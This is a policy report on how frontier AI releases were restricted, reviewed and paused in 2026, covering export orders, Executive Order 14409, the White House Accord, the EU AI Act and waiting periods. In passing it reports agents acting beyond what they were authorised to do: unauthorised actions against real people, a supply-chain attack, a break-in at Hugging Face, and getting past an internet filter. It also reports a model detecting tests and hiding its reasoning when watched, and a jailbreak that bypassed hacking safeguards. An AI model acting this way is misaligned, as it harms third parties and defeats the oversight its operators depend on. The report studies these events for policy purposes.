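Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic objected that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that applying this standard across the industry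 would stop nearly all new releases.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension prevented very little harm. But the government had some reason to worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. A full bypass of the safeguards would have given the public the abilities Anthropic was withholding, and an outside company had already found a partial bypass.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of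 work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than fixing one jailbreak.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures. If the scale had existed in June, the company and the government could at least have argued about the same measurements.

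### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI also limited who could use some abilities when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had just rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, a rating it had never given a model before. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a small group of testers can use the full abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

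Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google announced Argon on 30 September and at first restricted the whole model to some users.

| Model | What the public could use at launch | What selected users could use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Nothing | The model, for defensive security |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards |
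| GPT-6 Astra, September | A version that refuses advanced hacking requests | The full hacking abilities |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Nothing | The model |

Withholding a whole model also denies the public its help with medicine, programming and everything else. Blocking only the hacking requests avoids most of that loss, but safety then depends on safeguards that must work against everyone who signs up. Those safeguards matter more as public models get better at hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards, scored 67.6% on a hacking benchmark with the safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, available only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%.

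Choosing users carefully also does little to prevent harm that no user asked for. AISI is about as trustworthy a tester as a developer could choose, yet it reported that AI agents in one of its routine evaluations took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later analysed why Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people install.

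### Who gets protection first

Limited access lets a private company decide whose software gets checked first. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large American companies, and several of them, including Amazon and Google, are investors in Anthropic. There is a reasonable case for the choice, because these companies maintain software that billions of people use, and a fix in Windows or Linux protects anyone who installs it. But making a good choice once doesn't entitle Anthropic to keep making these decisions. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work. It still vets applicants through its own programmes, which have offered security teams three levels of access since October.

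Smaller firms get the shared fixes too, but nobody checks the software they wrote themselves. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations. It offers the rest its public models and a code-scanning product. Willison, an independent developer who wasn't among the trusted partners, thought the wait was a reasonable trade-off for giving the partners extra time. The wait is less reasonable for a hospital with old custom software and no security team, because it may still be unprepared when attackers get a similar model.

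Organisations outside the United States also risk losing access suddenly. When the government began to ease the June order, it first approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and foreign partners waited longer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Government control over access would therefore replace the company's choice with a political one, which could be worse for defenders in other countries.

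Access can also leak, and the risk grows with every organisation that joins. If each partner had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Such a leak is less serious than the leak of Meta's Llama weights, because Anthropic can close an account and, by default, keeps 30 days of data from Mythos users to look for misuse. The list of unpatched flaws is harder to protect, because security firms and hundreds of software projects also hold parts of it. Anyone who stole it could use each flaw, even without a Mythos account, until maintainers had fixed it and users had installed the fix.

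## Government review before release: the US framework of 2026

No US law required Anthropic to consult the government before it chose the first users of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Federal testers saw many unreleased models, but only because developers had agreed to show them. Over the following months the Trump administration built a review process on such agreements. The process is formally voluntary, although in June the government interrupted one release and delayed another.

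### From testing agreements to an executive order

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main tester of AI models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements from 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some on unreleased models. It mainly tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a president could probably close it without asking Congress. It had also just lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic.

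The administration was considering stricter rules at the same time. Trump planned to sign an executive order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The narrower order he signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier plan, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

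### What the order covers

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as one, based on classified tests of hacking ability. The order does not mention tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

A developer can ask whether a model is covered while still building it. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can use the model before its public release. If they used it for four weeks, for example, the public could wait up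 to 58 days from the start of the government's access.

The order also sets no pass mark. A developer whose model does badly has no duty under the order to fix or withhold it, and one clause prevents the order from being read as authority for a mandatory licence. If officials dislike the results, they can negotiate with the developer or look for power in another law. The developer couldn't sue to enforce the 30-day limit, because the order creates no rights against the government.

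Other parts of the order address the repair problem that Project Glasswing encountered. The order gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings and prioritize patches. It also directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

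### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI announced within days that it would comply with the order, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*. The first test came on 26 June, before the agencies had written the framework, which was due by 1 August. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, but gave it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for the limited preview and knew who the partners were.

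Quartz (2026) reports that there were about 20 of them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part in the approval process. OpenAI began the public release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started.

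This review went further than the order. It examined Sol's abilities in biology and general programming as well as hacking, and officials approved individual customers under a framework that did not yet exist. OpenAI's own tests had put Sol below the company's Critical level for hacking. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

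Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked the government "picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. He later described the review as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Without a public account of those concerns, outsiders can't tell whether the 13 days made the model safer.

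OpenAI said it agreed because a short preview offered the best route to a broad release. It had also just seen the government's export order take a rival's product, Fable 5, offline. The two explanations are compatible, since seeing that happen would make cooperation look like the best route.

### The unpublished framework

In late July it was still unclear which models the framework would cover and whether it would really be voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

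OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the draft framework. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, on the Croatian site tportal, cites Axios in reporting that the White House would share the criteria and test methods only with developers and researchers who needed them. The text was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a lot for Britain's AISI, whose tests provided much of the public evidence about Mythos Preview.

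Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive".

A developer can legally refuse to take part, but Mondaq expected participation to be close to mandatory because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That description fits GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had planned an open launch but waited for approval. It is harder to tell whether the description fits later models, because the secrecy would hide refusals as well as approvals.

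Just Security points out that the administration could make the review compulsory only under an existing law that grants the power or a new one from Congress, and expects the courts to block a permit system that had neither. The export order against Fable 5 avoided this problem by relying on export powers. But those powers concern foreign access, so they are poorly suited to a model that might be equally dangerous when Americans use it.

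### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process.

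The Accord covers more than the June order. It applies during training and includes biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems without being instructed to. But a model doesn't have to pass any test before release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so one company's audit could be much easier than another's.

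The framework has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". It may have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised controls it didn't have might face such a claim.

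According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January deadline, which is four months after the signing.

### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block

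In June Anthropic published a legislative proposal that would give the government the power to block a model's release, which the order does not grant. Amodei summarises the proposal in his essay and compares frontier models to aircraft, which need approval before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private evaluator that the government authorises and inspects.

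The government could then block a model, but only for risks in the four areas and with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to secure their models' weights and promptly report serious incidents.

A compute threshold works differently from the NSA's threshold. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. A standard estimate for the number of calculations needed to train a language model is

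$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose one model uses a trillion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. It needs about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ calculations, which is above both the $10^{25}$ line in EU law and the $10^{26}$ line in California's. A second model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ and falls below both.

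If the second model learned from the first one's outputs, it could nearly match it on some dangerous tasks and still escape mandatory tests. An ability test like the NSA's would catch it, but only after somebody had built and tested the model. Anthropic proposes using compute to decide which models must be tested and ability to decide which ones pass, which seems better than relying on either alone. The compute threshold would need regular revision, because better training methods reduce the computing that a given ability requires.

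On 30 November Amodei restated the blocking power to include internal training and deployment. This closes a large gap, since a rule about release does not cover a model that the developer uses only to build its successor. The broader power is also much harder to apply. To stop a training run, a regulator would need to know that the run existed, and with no finished model to examine, it would have to rely on tests of partly trained versions or on predictions from earlier models.

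### What European and state law can do

The European Commission already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act (2024). Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to $1.2 billion.

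However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. The Commission has to gather evidence, and may negotiate, before it acts, so it can end a release in Europe but will rarely prevent one. A model withdrawn there remains available everywhere else.

California, New York and Illinois have what Amodei calls transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They generally have 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

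SB 53 could still hold back a release indirectly. If a company's published framework ruled out releasing a model with certain abilities, releasing it anyway would break the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company that sells $3 billion of access in three months earns that in about 44 minutes. Bad publicity would probably deter such a company more than the fine.

| Instrument | What it asks of developers | Can it stop a release? |
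|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access for government testers | No, though the government can ask for a delay |
| US export controls | Keep the model from foreign nationals | In effect, as with Fable 5 |
| White House Accord | Internal checks, an external audit and board oversight | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports | Yes, within the EU and usually after launch |
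| California, New York and Illinois laws | Disclosure and incident reports | Not directly |
| Anthropic's proposal | Mandatory tests by a third party | Yes, if Congress enacted it |

### Does review protect the largest companies?

Smaller developers complain that the largest companies helped shape rules that others have not seen. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting on the framework, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

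Review also has fixed costs. If preparing for it costs $5 million in staff time and legal advice, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 10% for one with $50 million. A start-up with a single product has nothing else to sell while it waits. Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to want the criteria early, since they can't fix a published model to satisfy a later complaint.

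In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. These suspicions are reasonable, but Anthropic's proposal could still be good policy even if it benefits the company.

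The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts nearly every small company. Also, the two models the government delayed in June belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the largest developers have borne much of the burden so far. A White House official told Axios that the administration was working with many more companies than the three best-known ones.

The objection is convincing against a secret framework but much weaker against government review in general. Without making the tests less strict, the government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for a decision while keeping the test questions classified. It could also pay for small developers' tests.

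### Leverage over companies

An official who can delay a product worth billions can ask for things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market research group in Florida, warns that an administration could demand concessions in return for approval, including restrictions on what developers' models may say. The left-leaning Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family had invested.

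These examples are hypothetical, but some evidence supports the worry. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". OpenAI was still discussing a possible government shareholding with the same administration when it got approval for GPT-5.6. This does not prove that officials made either June decision for political reasons, and the Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate.

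Supporters of a statutory power can point out that officials already have this leverage without a statute. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes officials repeatedly intervening in individual companies without clear rules. A law could limit the grounds for blocking a model, require written reasons and let the developer appeal. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

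US law has a precedent for such limits. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must decide quickly, get prompt court review and bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected. Courts have not settled whether models or their outputs count as protected speech, but the same safeguards would suit a review of models either way. A deadline is especially important for models because a developer could lose most of its lead during a three-month court case, even if it won.

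A badly written law could make things worse, since a company can refuse an informal request more easily than a legal order. But officials currently exert strong informal pressure with almost no safeguards, so a narrow statute would probably reduce their leverage.

### What testers can measure in 30 days

Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval process "vibes-based" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS. More staff would help, but even the best testers would find some important things hard to measure in a month.

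Rare failures are the clearest case. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who run 3,000 independent tasks have a 74% chance of never seeing it, because

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3000} \approx 0.74.$$

Testers would need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs about once in 10,000 tasks. After release, customers running a million tasks a day would encounter it about 100 times daily. The behavior would be even harder to catch in a model that acts differently when it detects a test.

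Computing power is another constraint. OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. To match that in 30 days, the government would need about 970 A100s running continuously. OpenAI did not claim to have found every jailbreak, and it kept a process for repairing those that people discover later.

Thirty days is long enough to detect a large jump in a known ability, but not to establish that a model is safe. AISI needed only ten attempts per model to show that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack that earlier models could not. Testers can also start before the 30 days begin, since the order lets developers consult the government about models still in development.

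That limit is a reason to give testers earlier and longer access, and to keep monitoring models after release. It also weakens Amodei's comparison with aircraft, because engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear, but nobody has a comparable method for predicting a model's behaviour. A regulator with the power to block releases would often have to decide on incomplete evidence, and if it blocked every model whose safety was uncertain, it would block nearly all of them.

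### What the new Congress could pass

The Congress elected in November takes office on 3 January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts at a framework.

Giving CAISI a permanent legal basis would be a modest first step, and some lawmakers have drafted bills to do it. Congress could also require the administration to publish the framework, or turn the Accord's audits into law. Anthropic's proposal goes furthest, with mandatory tests and a power to block releases.

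Trump can veto any of these. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A party with 52 senators would need 15 from the other side. Without a veto, 218 votes are normally enough in the House, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate.

The administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, and Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A bill based on the Accord probably has the best chance of his signature, because the text he signed includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, could also influence his position. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's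 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February.

A bill that forced the president to disclose his decisions or defend them in court would limit his power, so a veto seems much more likely. Congress could attach it to a bill he wants, such as the annual defence authorisation, though he could still veto the whole package. Either chamber can hold hearings and subpoena the framework without his signature. The administration could contest the subpoena in court, and developers would probably release several more models before a judge ruled.

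## Holding models back: GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's waiting period

Developers can also hold a model back without a government order. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

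An agent's scope is the set of systems and actions that its user has permitted. For example, if a company asks an agent to look for flaws in its web server, the agent shouldn't break into a supplier's computer to get the server's password. A model that is excellent at the task can still go outside its scope, and a more capable model may do so more often because it can find more ways to reach its goal there.

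It is unclear from the description how strict OpenAI's standard was. GPT-6.1 Astra may have strayed more often than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, or OpenAI may have become less tolerant after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a newer Astra. The version number doesn't indicate whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or trained another model.

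### OpenAI's training pauses

A developer that shelves a release can still train the model further or use it internally. OpenAI also paused some of this work in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the pauses, which affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

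| Announced | What OpenAI paused | End |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | RL that prepared its latest models for deployment | After two weeks |
| 18 August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | 28 August |
| By 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | When OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |

Accounts of the September pause differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connects it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both could have contributed. OpenAI set no end date, but it had probably resumed at least some training by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

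A pause is most useful when the developer can find or fix something during it. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) credits OpenAI for an expensive decision in August, but points out that safety testers then found that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The extra weeks let OpenAI tighten its security, but they did not settle whether the model was safe, which is the most important question for release.

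### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic paused some of its own AI training in August. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety rules were followed. In September its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up.

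*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, lists steps that Anthropic has taken alone and outlines a law that would also bind its competitors. The step that got the most attention was delaying pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision.

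Anthropic is using the time to make its weights harder to steal and its models better aligned, meaning more likely to do what people intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others are now joining them, including some senior team leaders. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

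The six-week delay applies to training, but several news reports confused it with a pause in releases. The summary of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, uses similar language. Amodei also discloses a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models, which Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* both report. This pause has no fixed end date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains that it lasts until Anthropic's classifiers get better at catching misuse.

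The release pause is limited in scope. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that customers keep the current models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, so the pause either began after that or didn't cover it. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. This may matter more for safety than the release pause, because staff could otherwise use that model to build its successor before anyone outside the company had tried it.

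Outsiders can't confirm most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, and outsiders won't see when pretraining starts either. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights from theft, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That disclosure also means the delay was not new on 30 November.

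### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It calls the rule an experiment.

Alignment, security and other safety research is exempt. Staff could use a new model on its first day to look for flaws in Anthropic's network or to study why an older model deceives its users, but not to design a more efficient training method. The rule covers only research, so it doesn't by itself prevent Anthropic from selling the model during those two weeks.

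Some work is both safety and capabilities research. For example, researchers might use the new model to build practice tasks that teach its successor to follow instructions more closely. This would make the successor safer, but also more useful and probably better at long jobs. Anthropic decides how to classify such work. Tech Trenches objects that the company has named nobody to check that it observes the 14-day waiting period or to record which jobs used the model. Anthropic could address much of that objection by keeping a log and opening it to the outside evaluators who already work inside the company.

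The rule partly addresses a complaint from June. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued that to be consistent, a company that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should make sure its own staff can't use it. The waiting period meets that standard for only two weeks. Howard himself opposes slowing self-improvement and would rather spread the technology widely.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period substantially. He worries about full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people understanding or intervening. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei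 describes self-improvement as a spectrum that already includes mundane work such as writing code to filter data. A ban on all of it would be impractical, so he proposes limiting the speed instead. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows the reaction without stopping it.

The longer wait would give people more time to study a model before it influences another one. If a model had a hidden tendency to insert flaws in code, for instance, its developer would want to know before the model wrote its successor's training software. Fourteen days is less than half the time the June order allows federal testers.

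### How much a wait slows progress

Suppose that, once the newest model is allowed to help, developers need $B$ days to build the next one. Suppose also that no useful research happens during a wait of $w$ days. Each cycle then lasts $B+w$ days, and the wait takes up this share of it:

$$\frac{w}{B+w}.$$

| Days to build the next model | Share with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
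| 180 | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 90 | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 60 | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| 30 | 32% | 67% | 75% |
| 14 | 50% | 81% | 87% |

The wait takes up most of the cycle once it is longer than the time needed to build a new generation. Anthropic's 14-day wait would matter little while building takes months, and would take up most of the cycle only if building took less than two weeks. A 90-day wait would do so once building took less than three months.

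A waiting period has little effect on slow progress and a large effect on very fast progress, which is roughly how a control rod should behave. With a 90-day wait, new models could help build their successors at most about four times a year, however fast research became. The limit would be about six times a year with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait.

But research wouldn't stop during the wait, because developers could continue with the previous model, which may be nearly as good. If that model does a fraction $f$ of the research that the new model would do each day, a wait of $w$ days delays the next generation by $(1-f)w$ days, as long as the next model isn't finished before the wait ends. If the previous model is 80% as productive, a 60-day wait causes a 12-day delay, and a 14-day wait causes a delay of less than three days.

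*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, using a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, a 90-day wait would delay ASI by about six months.

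In September Amodei had hoped for a much longer delay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay progress by about a third of a year. Their estimate comes from a single simulation and depends on the older model being only slightly behind. If one generation were a very large improvement on the last, the wait would delay progress further. The proposed agency could also lengthen the wait.

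Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, made a simpler calculation. He assumed that six more generations would take AI beyond human control and that all progress would halt during each 14-day wait, which gives a total delay of $6 \times 14 = 84$ days. He called these assumptions optimistic. The simulation produced less than half that delay, which suggests he was right.

If research continues almost as well with the older model, a 60-day wait slows progress and sets Anthropic back only slightly. That weakens the argument that Anthropic can't adopt a longer wait on its own without losing too much of its lead. It could keep most of that lead and still get two months to study each new model, which seems to me the better reason to wait.

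### Shared thresholds and perplexity

Any waiting rule needs a way to decide which models it covers. Anthropic's applies to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's legal version to those with significantly greater capabilities, so somebody has to measure both. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on shared capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

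$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, which is a practical advantage over most tests of ability. It also falls fairly predictably. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the final value of a closely related measure from much smaller training runs. Developers could therefore agree in advance what safeguards a model needs at a given level, and anticipate when it will reach that level. Perplexity would also reflect many improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses.

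Comparing models from different companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with $-\ln p_i$ values that sum to 2,600. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000, their perplexities are $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and $e^{2.6}$, or about 13.5. Developers would need to divide the sum by the number of characters instead, use the same texts, and keep those texts secret so that nobody could train on them.

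Perplexity also misses much of what happens after pretraining. RL might raise a model's success on a programming task from 1 attempt in 20 to 15 in 20 without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Tools can add abilities without changing the weights. Pachocki's word "partly" matters because a threshold based on perplexity alone would miss some of the most dangerous improvements.

OpenAI published a broader commitment on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and ask every frontier developer to promise the same. Altman added that there should be limits on how intelligent such a system can get relative to people. Tech Trenches notes that the essay includes no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement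 body. Thresholds like Pachocki's could provide the number, but companies would still have to agree on who measures models against it and what happens when a model crosses it.

### Whether restraint can last

Six weeks is a significant delay relative to the gaps between competitors. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei thinks that the leading US developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a US competitor and 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. If the best time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, competitors' time horizons would grow by about 30% during the six weeks.

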